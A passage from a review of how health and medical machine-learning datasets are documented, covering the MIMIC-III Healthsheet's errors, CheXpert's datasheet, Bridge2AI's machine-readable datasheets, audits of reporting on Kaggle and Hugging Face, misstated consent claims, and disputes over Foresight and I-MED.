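### A filled field about the wrong patients

The most misleading entry, on whether and why the curators excluded any records during preprocessing, looks complete. It describes patients who had a breathing tube removed (extubation) while in intensive care and lists four grounds for exclusion: being under 18, an unplanned extubation, an extubation that was not the first of the hospital stay, and no earlier record of mechanical ventilation.

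These cannot be the criteria for MIMIC-III. The answer refers to "the MIMIC-IV cohort" and links to a journal article from 2021, so the team seems to have copied a later study's patient selection criteria. Those criteria do not fit MIMIC-IV as a whole either, since the selection Johnson and colleagues describe did not depend on ventilation. Elsewhere in the Healthsheet, the team states that the curators of MIMIC-III selected records by date and used no specific sampling.

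If an engineer who wants to predict which patients will need a ventilator believed this answer, she would conclude that every patient in MIMIC-III had been on one and that the dataset was useless for her purpose. Another user might assume that it contained no children and never check. An empty field would have given both a reason to look further. The entry is in effect an eleventh gap, because readers still do not know which patients MIMIC-III leaves out.

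Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend that a dataset's owners verify what others enter in a Healthsheet. Someone who built MIMIC-III would probably have noticed this mistake at once.

### The two multiple sclerosis datasets

The team repeated the exercise for two multiple sclerosis datasets: MSOAC, which holds clinical trial data, and Floodlight, which holds data from a smartphone app. The team published only a short summary of what was missing from each, so the comparison with MIMIC-III is less exact.

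The team easily found who funded MIMIC-III and MSOAC, but for Floodlight it could only assume from the website that the drug company Roche had paid. The questionnaire asks about funding because funding can shape which problems researchers study. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies funding lung cancer research. Only the MIMIC-III curators had published summary statistics, which can help users spot gaps in the data.

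One of the hardest things to establish was how the data were acquired. A clinical dataset can have hundreds of fields, each measured in its own way, and even the MIMIC-III documentation does not explain all of them.

Floodlight also keeps growing as people use the app, so a patient count can soon be out of date. Other researchers have derived their own versions of MIMIC-III, and some of these have become popular. The team does not expect the original curators to document every version and hopes that the research community will do so. If a derived version leaves out some patients, its users will depend on a volunteer to report the omission.

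### What insiders could add for CheXpert

CheXpert, the chest X-ray collection from Stanford Hospital, allows a partial comparison between how outsiders and a dataset's creators fill in a datasheet. *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021) answers the original datasheet's questions for CheXpert. Three of the five authors had helped create the dataset, while the first and last authors worked at another university. They drew mainly on the published paper, the project's website and the code repository, so many of their answers did not depend on inside knowledge.

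Five of the ten questions that the MIMIC-III team could not answer also appear in the datasheet.

| Question | MIMIC-III | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone notify the patients? | Not found | Not directly; the hospital has a general privacy notice |
| Has anyone analysed the impact on patients? | Not found | The images are anonymised |
| Is there a limit on retention? | Not found | None for the dataset |
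| Did the curators keep the unprocessed data? | Not found | Yes, in the hospital's systems |
| Do export controls or similar rules apply? | Not found | No |

The CheXpert group answered four of the five questions directly. On impact, it replied that names had been removed, which does not show that anyone considered how a model might affect patients, so a plain "no" would have been more useful.

The answer on notice is better but incomplete. Garbin and colleagues explain that the hospital tells all patients it may share their information with researchers, and they cite a version of its privacy notice from September 2013. The X-rays date from October 2002 to July 2017, so the hospital took many of them before that version existed. Earlier patients may have received a similar notice, but the datasheet does not mention one. It also paraphrases the 2013 notice, so readers have to follow a reference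 to see the text.

The datasheet reports that consent was waived for de-identified data in line with federal guidelines, but it gives no reasons for the waiver. Patients can ask the hospital to leave them out of future research, but they cannot have their images removed from CheXpert. By March 2021, people using 6,430 email addresses had downloaded the dataset.

Another answer in the 2021 datasheet is now out of date. According to the datasheet, the raw images and the radiologists' reports will not become public, to protect patients' privacy. Three years later, *CheXpert Plus* (2024) released 223,228 pairs of X-rays and reports, with the images in DICOM, the standard format in hospitals. The new curators may have protected patients well, but anyone who relied on the datasheet would have believed that the reports would stay inside the hospital. The datasheet also does not make clear whether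 "future research" included a second release of the same patients' data.

The group documented labels best, where radiologists had taken part and the details were available. For pneumonia, the training set has 6,039 positive labels and 18,770 uncertain ones, so how a model handles uncertain labels will matter a great deal. The datasheet also shows that about 15% of the patients supplied half of the images, and that the training set includes only three infants.

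The outsiders who documented MIMIC-III, however, were more candid about sensitive data. Both forms include a question about whether the data might be considered sensitive, with health data as an example. Garbin and colleagues answered "No" for CheXpert, a collection of labelled chest X-rays. The MIMIC-III team said that its dataset contained health data and listed religion, insurance and ethnicity among the fields. On whether the dataset contained confidential data, the team wrote, "We believe it does not, but could not guarantee". The CheXpert group said there was no private data. Although makers know more about their dataset, they also have more to lose by expressing doubt about it.

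Some users seem to have learned of the answers in CheXpert's datasheet, even though the dataset's page did not link to it. *SHAMSUL* (2023), a study of models that read chest X-rays, reports that Stanford did not notify patients individually and that patients cannot have their data removed. This information can easily get lost when others reuse the images. *CheXpert chest radiograph dataset sample* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2025) describes a sample of CheXpert on a short structured card. The card's ethical review field describes a study of publicly available data that was exempt from ethical approval. That may be accurate for the study, but the entry does not mention that Stanford had waived the patients' consent.

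### Bridge2AI and the work behind a full answer

The documentation for MIMIC-III and CheXpert came years after staff had recorded the data. Bridge2AI, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, funds four projects that plan for machine learning and documentation from the start. They cover intensive care, human cells, voice recordings and type 2 diabetes. The diabetes project, AI-READI, recruits volunteers, who all give written informed consent. Its curators wrote the consent form, so they know what participants agreed to.

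The AI-READI team chose to write a Healthsheet. Project members Heinke and colleagues report that it required more than 15 people and took more than two months. Caufield, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Standards in the Preparation of Biomedical Research Metadata*, call the work "a laborious task", though they expect later Healthsheets to go faster. If a funded project with consent forms on file needs that much effort, a hospital department with old records and no documentation budget will struggle to match it.

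The work also continues after the first release. The second version of the dataset covered 1,067 participants, and the third-year release covers 2,280, according to dkNET's *Bridge2AI AI-READI Year 3 Data Release Now Available*. For each release, someone has to check whether the counts, exclusions and terms of access are still correct.

### Documentation that software can read

Partly because of this burden, Bridge2AI is moving towards machine-readable documentation. Each fact is stored in a named field with a fixed meaning, so a program can find it without interpreting a paragraph. Caufield and colleagues describe how a working group translated the datasheet's questions into LinkML, a language for defining such fields.

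One result is a structured datasheet for the second version of the diabetes data, AI-READI Consortium's *Flagship Dataset of Type 2 Diabetes from the AI-READI Project* (2024). Four of its fields look like this, with the description shortened:

```
is_deidentified:
  description: no protected health information;
    sex, race/ethnicity and medication removed
  identifiable_elements_present: false
ethical_reviews: []
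data_protection_impacts: []
retention_limit: ''
```

The first field contains a description for people and a "false" for software. A program could use the "false" to search thousands of datasets for those whose curators report no identifying details. But the "false" is as unqualified as the "No" in the CheXpert datasheet, and a program that reads only that line will pass on the claim without the explanation.

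The other three fields are empty. An ethics board approved AI-READI, so the empty brackets after "ethical_reviews" mean only that no person or program entered the review. This sheet is separate from the team's Healthsheet, so its blanks do not show that the curators left those questions unanswered. A machine-readable format needs different values for "no", "unknown" and "not applicable" to keep the distinction that the Healthsheet makes by asking for the reason behind every N/A.

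The sheet has no entry for consent at all. For the invented Harbour Eye Set, a consent record in the same style, with field names that are also invented, might be:

```
consent:
  obtained: false
  waiver_reference: HE-22-117
  waiver_date: 2022-05-04
  uses_approved: detection of diabetic eye disease
  companies_considered_by_board: true
  notice_before_march_2018: none found
```

Software could check a company's plans against the approved use, as it can with the Data Use Ontology's codes. Unlike those codes, this record also shows that the patients did not consent. The entry "none found" shows that someone looked for an earlier notice.

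Croissant is a widely discussed format of this kind for describing machine-learning datasets. Its advantage over a PDF, according to Caufield and colleagues, is that common model-building tools such as TensorFlow can use a Croissant description directly. An engineer could then load the data and their documentation together, so the two are less likely to become separated. Two of the Bridge2AI projects, on cells and on voice, are working to generate Croissant descriptions automatically from records they already keep. This saves labour, but the descriptions will omit the consent terms if those records do.

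One of the experts interviewed for the Healthsheet wanted to move as much as possible from written documents into computer systems that could enforce it. This would suit rules such as "type 2 diabetes research only", which AI-READI imposes on its users. A warning that the oldest patients may not have seen a privacy notice would be much harder to enforce.

Bridge2AI also uses language models to fill in the fields. Its *D4D Examples* explains that, for curated datasheets, AI extracts the information and subject experts then check it. This check matters because a generated datasheet can leave out important information. In Bridge2AI's *AI READI (GPT-5 Synthesized)*, a datasheet generated in November 2025, the entry for discouraged uses begins "Not specified" and refers users to the licence and data use agreement. The structured datasheet from three months earlier states that the data may be used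 only for type 2 diabetes research. The GPT-5 version also has no entry on consent, although every participant consented in writing.

### Datasheets for clinical notes

Free text is especially hard to document because names and places can appear anywhere in it. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a datasheet for collections of clinical notes, with more questions about privacy than the Healthsheet has. Curators must give the de-identification method, their assumptions about the remaining risk, the procedure for manual checks and a threat model, which describes who might try to identify patients and how. They should also report what they do not know. For example, if their software tends to miss names in discharge summaries written from a template, they should state which notes are affected and how they plan to check them.

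The group's examples of mandatory fields do not include consent. This omission would not have come up in its worked example, which uses 498,000 synthetic notes that describe no real patients. Nobody had to find an old privacy notice or explain a waiver, so the example shows that the form can work technically but not that a hospital could complete it.

Imanov and colleagues also want to score a datasheet's completeness and block a new version of the dataset if the score falls. This would stop a curator from quietly deleting an awkward entry. But if the score simply counted filled fields, the extubation criteria in the MIMIC-III Healthsheet would get full credit, while an honest "could not be found" might lower the score.

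Another part of their proposal would do more to prevent such an error. Software would log each processing step as it happens, including the query and filters that selected the patients, and store a digital fingerprint of the resulting file. Curators could publish this log even when they cannot release the notes. With such a log for MIMIC-III, nobody would have needed to reconstruct its exclusions years later from another study's paper.

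## Audits of how published health datasets are documented

The gaps in the MIMIC-III Healthsheet concern a single dataset. To find out how common such gaps are, researchers audit published work. They gather many papers or datasets, list the facts the documentation should contain, and count how often each fact appears.

### What 201 papers reported about their data

*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) audits research that uses language models to detect mental illness from what people write or say. In January 2025, the team searched five databases of medical, engineering and language research. They screened 2,472 papers, read 263 in full and kept 201, all from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 133 used posts from social media or online forums, 62 used material such as interviews and therapy transcripts, and ten used health records.

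The table gives their main counts. The last row comes from Gibson and colleagues' study of the stroke and diabetes tables on Kaggle.

| Fact about the data | How many reported it | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 172 of 201 papers (85.6%) | Bleuze and colleagues |
| Number of participants | 79 of 201 papers (39.3%) | Bleuze and colleagues |
| Standard psychiatric tool or classification behind the labels | 64 of 201 papers (31.8%) | Bleuze and colleagues |
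| Any demographic details | 43 of 201 papers (21.4%) | Bleuze and colleagues |
| Age | 35 of 201 papers (17.4%) | Bleuze and colleagues |
| Sex or gender | 32 of 201 papers (15.9%) | Bleuze and colleagues |
| Ethnicity or cultural background | 11 of 201 papers (5.5%) | Bleuze and colleagues |
| When, where, why and how someone collected the data | 0 of 2 datasets | Gibson and colleagues |

Most papers gave the number of texts, but 60.7% did not give the number of people the texts came from. For example, a popular depression dataset from eRisk, a series of research competitions, originally contained 531,000 Reddit posts from 892 people, 137 of whom were classed as depressed. If a paper gives only the number of posts, readers may think the study covers far more people than it does.

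In that dataset, a user counted as depressed after unambiguously stating a diagnosis in a post. The comparison group included some people who wrote in a depression forum without mentioning a diagnosis, and a few of them may well have been depressed. Of the papers reviewed, 137 used their own labelling methods, such as keyword searches, or did not explain how they had identified the condition. Only 17 specified that trained clinicians had supplied the labels.

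Of the 153 papers on English text, 75 never stated that the text was in English. This omission is hard to excuse, because the researchers obviously knew the language and no privacy rule or lost file prevented them from reporting it. They probably thought it did not need stating.

Social media datasets generally do not include demographic details, so many authors had no ages or ethnic groups to report. Saying so would still have helped readers. The count does not distinguish authors who left out these details from authors who never had them. Although 52 papers mentioned that their data might not represent the people the model was meant for, only 43 gave any demographic details, so at least nine raised the problem without giving readers figures to judge it by.

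Bleuze and colleagues do not say how many papers reported consent or ethics approval, although they note that social media users can rarely consent to the collection of their posts. Such a count would be useful but easy to misread, because a paper with no consent statement may use a dataset whose curators have signed consent forms from every participant, and a consent statement may only reflect the assumptions of a paper's authors.

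The review also counts papers rather than datasets. If 40 papers used the eRisk posts and left out the number of people, the review would record 40 omissions, even though anyone could look the number up in the dataset's description. But nine of the ten papers based on health records used private datasets, so outsiders probably have nowhere else to find details those papers left out. Finally, one researcher extracted the facts from all 201 papers and nobody repeated the work, so the researcher may have missed some statements.

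### A reported figure can still mislead

Auditors usually record whether a fact is present, but finding out what a figure means takes a closer reading. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko, 2026) describes a model trained on MIMIC-IV and eICU, two American intensive care databases. The paper reports age, sex and ethnicity in detail, and an audit would rightly credit it for this.

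However, their percentages are shares of predictions, not of patients. The model makes a new prediction every six hours, and the table of characteristics counts each one separately, so someone who stayed for two weeks counts many more times than someone who left after two days. The 51,833 hospital stays used to develop the model produced about 269,000 predictions, or roughly five per stay. White patients account for 71.5% of the predictions, but their share of the patients could be higher or lower.

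Hourani and colleagues label the table clearly, so the mistake would be the auditor's. They also explain that they left out the oldest patients because the curators had masked those patients' exact ages to protect privacy. A user who saw only the median age of 66 would not know about this exclusion.

### Documentation on open platforms

Audits of datasets themselves have often looked at Kaggle and Hugging Face. The best-known is *Copycats*, in which Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) selected the ten most-cited datasets in each of three fields: medical images, ordinary images and text. They ranked the datasets using Papers with Code, a website that matched research papers with code and data. They had expected well-known medical datasets such as BraTS, a set of brain tumour scans, to make the list, but these did not appear, so another index might have produced a different sample.

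The group found vague licences, duplicates, missing details about patients and scanners, and a lack of permanent identifiers that would let a user find the same dataset again. Licences were also a problem outside medicine, where eight of the ten image datasets, including some that almost every machine-learning student has used, did not specify one. A missing licence is mostly a legal nuisance for a collection of handwritten digits, but for chest X-rays it also leaves users not knowing the conditions under which the hospital released the images.

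How well a dataset is documented depends heavily on where it is hosted. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues compared four scientific hosts and found that only PhysioNet, which hosts MIMIC, consistently collected detailed documentation. But common machine-learning software does not connect directly to these hosts, so many engineers know them less well than Kaggle or Hugging Face. Hugging Face provides a form for documenting a dataset, but at the time of the audit it did not require uploaders to complete it. As a result, an engineer could often load a poorly documented copy more easily than the original.

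Even careful curators had no standard way to announce corrections. The curators of LIDC-IDRI, a collection of lung scans, announced errors and label updates in red type on its website. The ChestXray14 page listed derived datasets alongside job advertisements. Anyone who had downloaded either dataset from another site would have missed these notices.

*DCA-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for software that looks for faults in datasets, drew on eight platforms and reports that many datasets had no licence on their data cards. Asked for clarification, Kaggle's support team replied that "Kaggle is a neutral platform in hosting competitions and data". That position is reasonable for a platform, but it leaves uploaders and users to check licences, which uploaders may not know and users may not ask about.

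These audits describe the platforms as they were in 2024. More recent work suggests that users still run into the same gaps. *MedHEB* (2026), a benchmark released in November, combines many existing medical datasets and lists the terms of use for each. The entry for MIMIC-CXR names the exact version of the licence. The entry for LC25000, a set of pathology images, is "N/A", with a link to a Kaggle user's page, and the entry for RFMiD, a set of retinal photographs, is "Other". OmniMedVQA is a compilation with no single licence, so a user would have to check each of its sources. Writing "N/A" is more honest than guessing, but it could mean either that no licence applies or that nobody could find one.

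### How a copy loses its documentation

People who repost medical datasets probably mean to help. The original may come in an awkward hospital format, with a spreadsheet of patient details and a long agreement. Someone converts the scans to small image files, sorts them into folders by diagnosis and uploads them. A model needs only images and labels to learn, and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues report that often nothing else remains on the open platforms.

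Without patient ID numbers, demographic details or the name of the scanner, users can no longer check for overlap between training and test data, differences between groups or confounding. The group suspects that many datasets lost age and sex during this kind of tidying rather than through efforts to protect patients. Annotators usually cannot estimate these details from a scan afterwards, as they could from a street photograph.

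In *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs*, Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about the drawbacks of using a copy of a dataset. They trained a model to recognise broken bones using 420 X-rays downloaded from Kaggle. The original images, in the Mendeley Data repository, came from two hospital laboratories, and a consultant surgeon had verified the labels. According to its documentation, the Kaggle version's curator had removed corrupted and duplicate files and shrunk the images. The Kaggle version also came already divided into training, validation and test sets.

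The team could not confirm that the Kaggle images were the same as the originals or find out who had divided them. Both versions contain 420 X-rays, which is odd if the copier removed some. The deleted files may have been among the artificially altered images in the original dataset, but this is unclear from the documentation.

Even before the dataset was copied to Kaggle, its documentation lacked the number of patients, their ages and a breakdown by part of the body. Bachir and colleagues therefore could not rule out that X-rays of one patient were in both the training and the test data. Their model missed about 23% of the fractured images in a test set of only 42, and even this result may be too favourable because of the possible overlap. Whoever copied the dataset had removed duplicate files, but that step would not remove different X-rays of the same wrist.

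Licences can also change when one dataset builds on another. CT-RATE, a collection of chest scans, has a licence that forbids commercial use and requires adaptations to carry the same terms. Users need permission to download it, and further conditions limit its use to academic, research and educational purposes. RadGenome-Chest CT, which builds on CT-RATE, has a licence that allows commercial use. Its creators may have intended this licence to cover only their own additions, but a company that read only that licence could conclude that it was free to train a product on the scans.

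This discrepancy is visible because *RadGenome-Anatomy* (2026), a third dataset in the chain, lists both licences. It follows the stricter terms, uses the data only for research and does not redistribute the original scans or reports.

A licence also gives only the publisher's permission and does not show what the patients allowed. Bachir and colleagues cite the X-rays' open licence in their ethics statement and say that they needed neither consent nor an ethics board's approval to study public, de-identified images. They do not report whether the two hospitals had asked the patients before releasing the images, and a user of the Kaggle copy would have no obvious way to find out.

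Some derived datasets keep the access conditions of their source. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* names MIMIC-CXR as the source of all its data, and the derived dataset is also distributed through PhysioNet. Access works much as it does for MIMIC-IV, but users must also publish the code behind any paper that uses the images. The ban on sharing protects patients and helps keep the documentation with the files, since anyone who reposts the files without it breaks the agreement.

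Suppose someone reposted the 52,000 photographs in the invented Harbour Eye Set as two folders, one for diabetic eye disease and one for healthy eyes. The repost would omit the wording of the waiting-room poster and the ethics board's limits on use. If a patient later objected, the curator's request to delete her photographs would never reach people who had downloaded the repost.

One partial remedy is a public index of what has happened to each dataset since its release. *In the Picture*, the 2025 review of medical imaging datasets, comes with a website that links datasets to later research about them. A user who knows the original name of a dataset could look there for new labels or reports of errors. A user with a renamed copy would first have to work out which dataset it came from.

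### Models built on data of unknown origin

No original is known for the stroke and diabetes tables on Kaggle. Alexander Gibson found them while looking for data for his doctorate, and told Retraction Watch that he "kept looking" for their source but found no information. He and his colleagues then checked both tables against nine TRIPOD+AI items on the origin of data and could not verify that either table was authentic.

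Models built on the tables were used even though the tables had no known origin. Besides the three models with evidence of use in clinical practice, Gibson and colleagues found one cited in a medical device patent, and 86 review articles that cited models built on the tables. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, developers had turned another 11 models into computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online. Practical recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers. Journals have been slow to react. In July 2026 the team's university, QUT (2026), reported seven retractions, less than 6% of the 125 studies.

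Review articles can make data that nobody can trace look as respectable as a hospital's records by listing both as the same kind of source. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* groups the papers it reviewed by data source: ten used Kaggle data, three used electronic health records and two used disease registries. Health records and registries come from a hospital or public body, but Kaggle is only the website where the researchers found the files.

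The study does not show how common such tables are. The researchers chose these two because they lacked a clear origin and many people had used them. Kaggle hosts more than 550,000 datasets, some of them well documented. The researchers told Retraction Watch that the problem might extend to thousands of papers across several repositories, an estimate that seems plausible given how quickly they found 125.

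Data of unknown origin may still come from real patients, but then nobody can say what those patients agreed to or whether a hospital knew of the release. If the data were invented, models trained on them have no basis for predicting anyone's stroke. Neither possibility is acceptable for a tool used in care. Gibson and colleagues recommend that both journals and repositories require researchers to report where their data came from. Repositories need to do this too because a journal receives only the finished paper, when the researchers may already have spent months on the data and have a strong reason to defend them.

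### How later papers restate consent

Researchers who reuse a dataset often write their own summary of its ethics, which can be less accurate than the curator's original statement. In *A medical multimodal large language model for future pandemics*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) present Med-MLLM, a model trained on chest images, medical reports and clinical notes. They write that for the public data, "all necessary patient/participant consent has been obtained" and that institutions have archived the forms.

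The paper lists 13 sources, and the statement about consent does not fit all of them. Ethics boards waived consent for MIMIC-III and CheXpert, so the patients in those datasets did not give it. PubMed, also listed, is a database of scientific literature and has no patients of its own. The link for a set of tuberculosis X-rays from Shenzhen leads to a Kaggle user's page rather than to the hospital or the original curators, which makes the claim harder to check.

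Liu and colleagues tested their model on COVID-HCH, which contains records from 91 patients, but it is not among the 13 listed sources. Readers cannot tell whether the statement about "public data" covers those patients. The description of privacy measures gives sex and gender as examples of the details that curators had removed from all the datasets, but MIMIC-III has a gender field.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same sentence in a later paper, *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis*, which describes DrugGPT, a system that answers questions about medicines. They write that they used 11 public datasets for which "the necessary patient/participant consent has been obtained". Most of the 11 had no patients or participants who could have been asked for consent.

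| What the datasets contain | Datasets | Individual patients involved |
|---|---|---|
| Examination questions | MedQA-USMLE, MedMCQA, MMLU-Medicine | None |
| Facts about drugs, or questions about research findings | Drug-Effects, DDI-Corpus, DrugBank-QA, COVID-Moderna, PubMedQA | None |
| Published case reports | ADE-Corpus-v2 | Patients in the reports |
| Conversations with doctors | ChatDoctor | Patients who wrote to the doctors |
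| Questions about hospital discharge notes | MIMIC-DrugQA | Patients in MIMIC-IV |

MIMIC-DrugQA uses notes from MIMIC-IV, for which the Boston hospital's board waived consent. The conversations in ChatDoctor raise a question about consent, because people wrote to a doctor about their symptoms and may not have expected a company or university to reuse their messages. Zhou and colleagues' blanket statement about 11 datasets does not resolve this question. They are also inconsistent about access, calling all 11 datasets public but elsewhere describing MIMIC-IV as restricted.

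The two papers share several authors, so the team may have reused the sentence without checking it against the new list of datasets. Two papers from overlapping teams cannot show how common the habit is.

Most readers would take the statement that researchers obtained all necessary consent to mean that the patients had agreed, particularly after reading that the forms are in an archive. But the statement is also strictly true if a board waived consent, because no consent was then necessary.

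Hourani and colleagues are much more careful about MIMIC-IV and eICU, and do not imply that the patients had consented. They report that ethics boards approved the collection and sharing of the data, that access is restricted and that the records contain no direct identifiers. They explain that informed consent "was not required" because they worked only with de-identified records.

Their statement still leaves out one fact. It explains why the three researchers did not need to ask anyone, but not why the Boston hospital had not asked its patients in the first place. Adding that the hospital's board had waived consent would have made it exact. For a paper with many sources, such as the one on Med-MLLM, an exact statement might read:

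> *This example is invented.* Ethics boards waived consent for MIMIC-III and CheXpert. PubMed is a database of scientific literature, so consent does not apply to it. We have not established whether patients consented to the release of the other ten datasets. We did not contact any patients.

An auditor who looked only for a statement that patients had consented would find one in the paper by Liu and colleagues but not in the invented example. To avoid rating the wrong paper higher, auditors would have to compare each statement with the documentation of every dataset it covers, which takes far longer than searching for the word "consent". Journals could make this easier by asking authors for one line on each dataset, with a link to the curator's account of what patients were told.

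## Disputes and breaches involving health datasets

Audits count missing and misleading entries but seldom show whether anyone suffered as a result. A dispute starts with an injury or an allegation, so one can ask which entry, if filled in truthfully, would have prevented or exposed it. The answer depends on the kind of failure. In a failure of disclosure, patients or their doctors do not learn about a use. In a failure of permission, someone uses the data in a way that the rules or the patients' consent do not allow. In a failure of control, data reach people who should not have them.

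Three cases have enough of a public record to test this: an English AI model trained partly on family doctors' records gathered for COVID-19 research, an Australian radiology company's sharing of scans, and a series of leaks of UK Biobank data. All three became public because reporters, doctors or campaigners took an interest, so they can show how failures happen but can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

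### Foresight and the records collected for COVID-19

Foresight is a generative model that predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, including admissions, diagnoses and medications.

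Some of these records came from general practitioners (GPs), England's family doctors. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, had collected them under the COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020, according to its *GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research (COVID-19) (GDPPR)*. NHS England told patients in its *General practice transparency notice* that it used and shared the data "for COVID-19 purposes only". Patients could keep their GP records out of the collection by registering a Type 1 objection with their GP.

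Foresight received permission through an existing data agreement. The health minister Merron (2025), in *NHS*, told Parliament that the agreement covered a whole programme of research on COVID-19 and heart disease, led by the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). An independent group had reviewed the agreement eight times between 2020 and 2022, and a professional advisory group had advised on it in June 2020 and July 2021. Individual projects then needed approval only from the programme's own board, which included an NHS England representative who had to agree. Foresight's latest approval is dated 22 December 2023, almost two and a half years after the professional group last gave advice.

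That group includes members from the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). Yet when HDR UK announced the model in May 2025, both bodies said they had not known it was being trained on the GP data. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, the BMA's David Wrigley said it was unclear whether the correct processes had been followed. In a statement from RCGP (2025), the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". The two bodies' joint committee called for a pause and asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator.

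NHS England replied that patient privacy was central to the project and that strict controls were in place. The data and the trained model stay inside its secure data environment, a computing platform where only approved researchers can work. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model. Security controls could not resolve the GPs' complaint, because it did not concern a leak.

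In a 2025 complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations*, the campaign group medConfidential alleged that Foresight had bypassed the review that NHS England promises for GP data. The group also alleged that NHS England wrongly treated the records as no longer personal once it had replaced names and NHS numbers with codes. These are a campaigner's allegations, but the ICO guidance quoted in the complaint does classify such coded data as personal.

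NHS England paused the Foresight project while its data protection officer reviewed it. NHS England had already told the programme to start no new projects under the agreement, according to the minutes in its *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025). Its *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) show that the advisory group was still receiving confidential updates in August. In September the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, according to its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). The ICO does not appear to have published a finding on whether the project was lawful.

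Two documentation fields are relevant to this dispute, the first being the list of approvals. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register, names the COVID-19 GP data in its technical summary and describes the model in plain language, but its field for "Other approval committees" is blank. A full answer would have named the programme's board, given the dates of the professional group's advice on the wider agreement, and stated whether that group had seen this project. If someone had sent such an entry to the GP bodies in December 2023, they could have objected about 17 months earlier, but publishing it on a website they had no reason to check might have made no difference.

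The second field is permitted use, where a truthful entry would have helped less. UK LLC's *General Practice Extraction Service (GPES) Data for Pandemic Planning and Research (GDPPR)* documents an extract of the same GP data for 202,817 people. It gives the correct rule under restrictions on use: "Research must be related to COVID-19." Foresight's researchers could argue that they complied, since they proposed to predict who would fall ill with COVID-19 and to prepare for future pandemics. But they also hoped to screen people for any disease and to simulate clinical trials, and NHS England's page on the project lists a plan to "expand use cases beyond COVID-19-related research". A GP could fairly read the rule as excluding much of this.

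Even specialists disagreed on how to apply it. On 12 June 2025, NHS England's advisory group considered the programme's last eight projects, excluding Foresight. The minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) show that the group supported four and declined to support the other four, with members split on several. The group supported a study of how people with an irregular heartbeat used health care before and after the pandemic, but not one on the pandemic's effect on emergency visits for dental problems, because most members thought COVID-19 was not central enough to it. The group also found that none of the eight project documents made clear which datasets the researchers would use.

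The doctors whose patients' records were used for Foresight should have been told but were not, and whether that use was permitted remains in dispute. When a rule is as vague as "related to COVID-19", the documentation needs to name who decides borderline cases and list past decisions. A researcher planning a general-purpose model would then know to ask before training it.

### I-MED and the scans shared with an AI company

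In Australia, a regulator reached a conclusion about the sharing of patient data by I-MED Radiology Network, which runs about 250 clinics. I-MED set up a joint venture, Annalise.ai, with the AI company Harrison.ai. According to the OAIC's *Statement on closure of preliminary inquiries with I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise*, I-MED gave the venture patient data between 2020 and 2022 to train a model that helps doctors read scans. The law firm Corrs notes in *De-identified data and AI* that I-MED neither told the patients nor asked for their consent.

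The sharing became widely known only in September 2024, when the news site Crikey reported it. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) then made preliminary inquiries, the step before a formal investigation. It considered three privacy principles, which CAIDE's *Patient Data and Training AI* summarises as open and transparent management of personal information, notification of its collection, and limits on its use or disclosure.

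According to InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*, I-MED argued that it had not needed to give notice or obtain consent because de-identified data are not personal information under the Privacy Act. I-MED Radiology says in its *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* that it followed de-identification frameworks developed by the OAIC and by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Harrison.ai said that consent was I-MED's responsibility, according to the consultancy RSM.

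The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined samples of I-MED's scans and other patient data. In its *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published on 31 July 2025, privacy commissioner Carly Kind accepted that I-MED had de-identified the data enough that they were no longer personal information. She ended the inquiries without regulatory action and presented the matter as "a case study of good privacy practice".

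That finding is stronger evidence than a curator's own assurance, because an outsider looked at the data. It is also narrower than a general clearance of I-MED. Because the data fell outside the Privacy Act, the commissioner did not need to decide whether patients should have received a notice. She did not find that they had agreed to the sharing or would have expected it.

A truthful entry under notice and consent, the relevant documentation field, would have read roughly: "We did not tell patients or ask for their consent, because we regard the data as de-identified." On the commissioner's reasoning, this entry would not have changed the legal outcome. But if I-MED had published it in 2020, patients could have learned of this four years before the press reports, and complained or chosen another clinic. Patients would not have seen a datasheet kept inside the two companies, though, and a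 private training set is less likely than a public one to come with a document that outsiders can read.

An entry on the dataset's size would also have prevented some confusion. In 2024, Information Age's *Patient data used to train Aussie startup's AI* referred to hundreds of thousands of scans, while RSM, drawing on later disclosures, gives "less than 30 million" images and reports. The second figure is only an upper limit, but the difference matters to a patient who wants to know how likely the companies are to have used her X-ray.

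I-MED's disclosure was inadequate, but the law did not treat this as a breach. The regulator found no problem with permission and took no action over how the company handled the data.

### UK Biobank and the copies on the open web

UK Biobank holds genetic, lifestyle and health data that 500,000 volunteers provided for medical research. It decides which researchers may use the data, and more than 22,000 in 60 countries have done so, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, an editorial from the BMJ Group.

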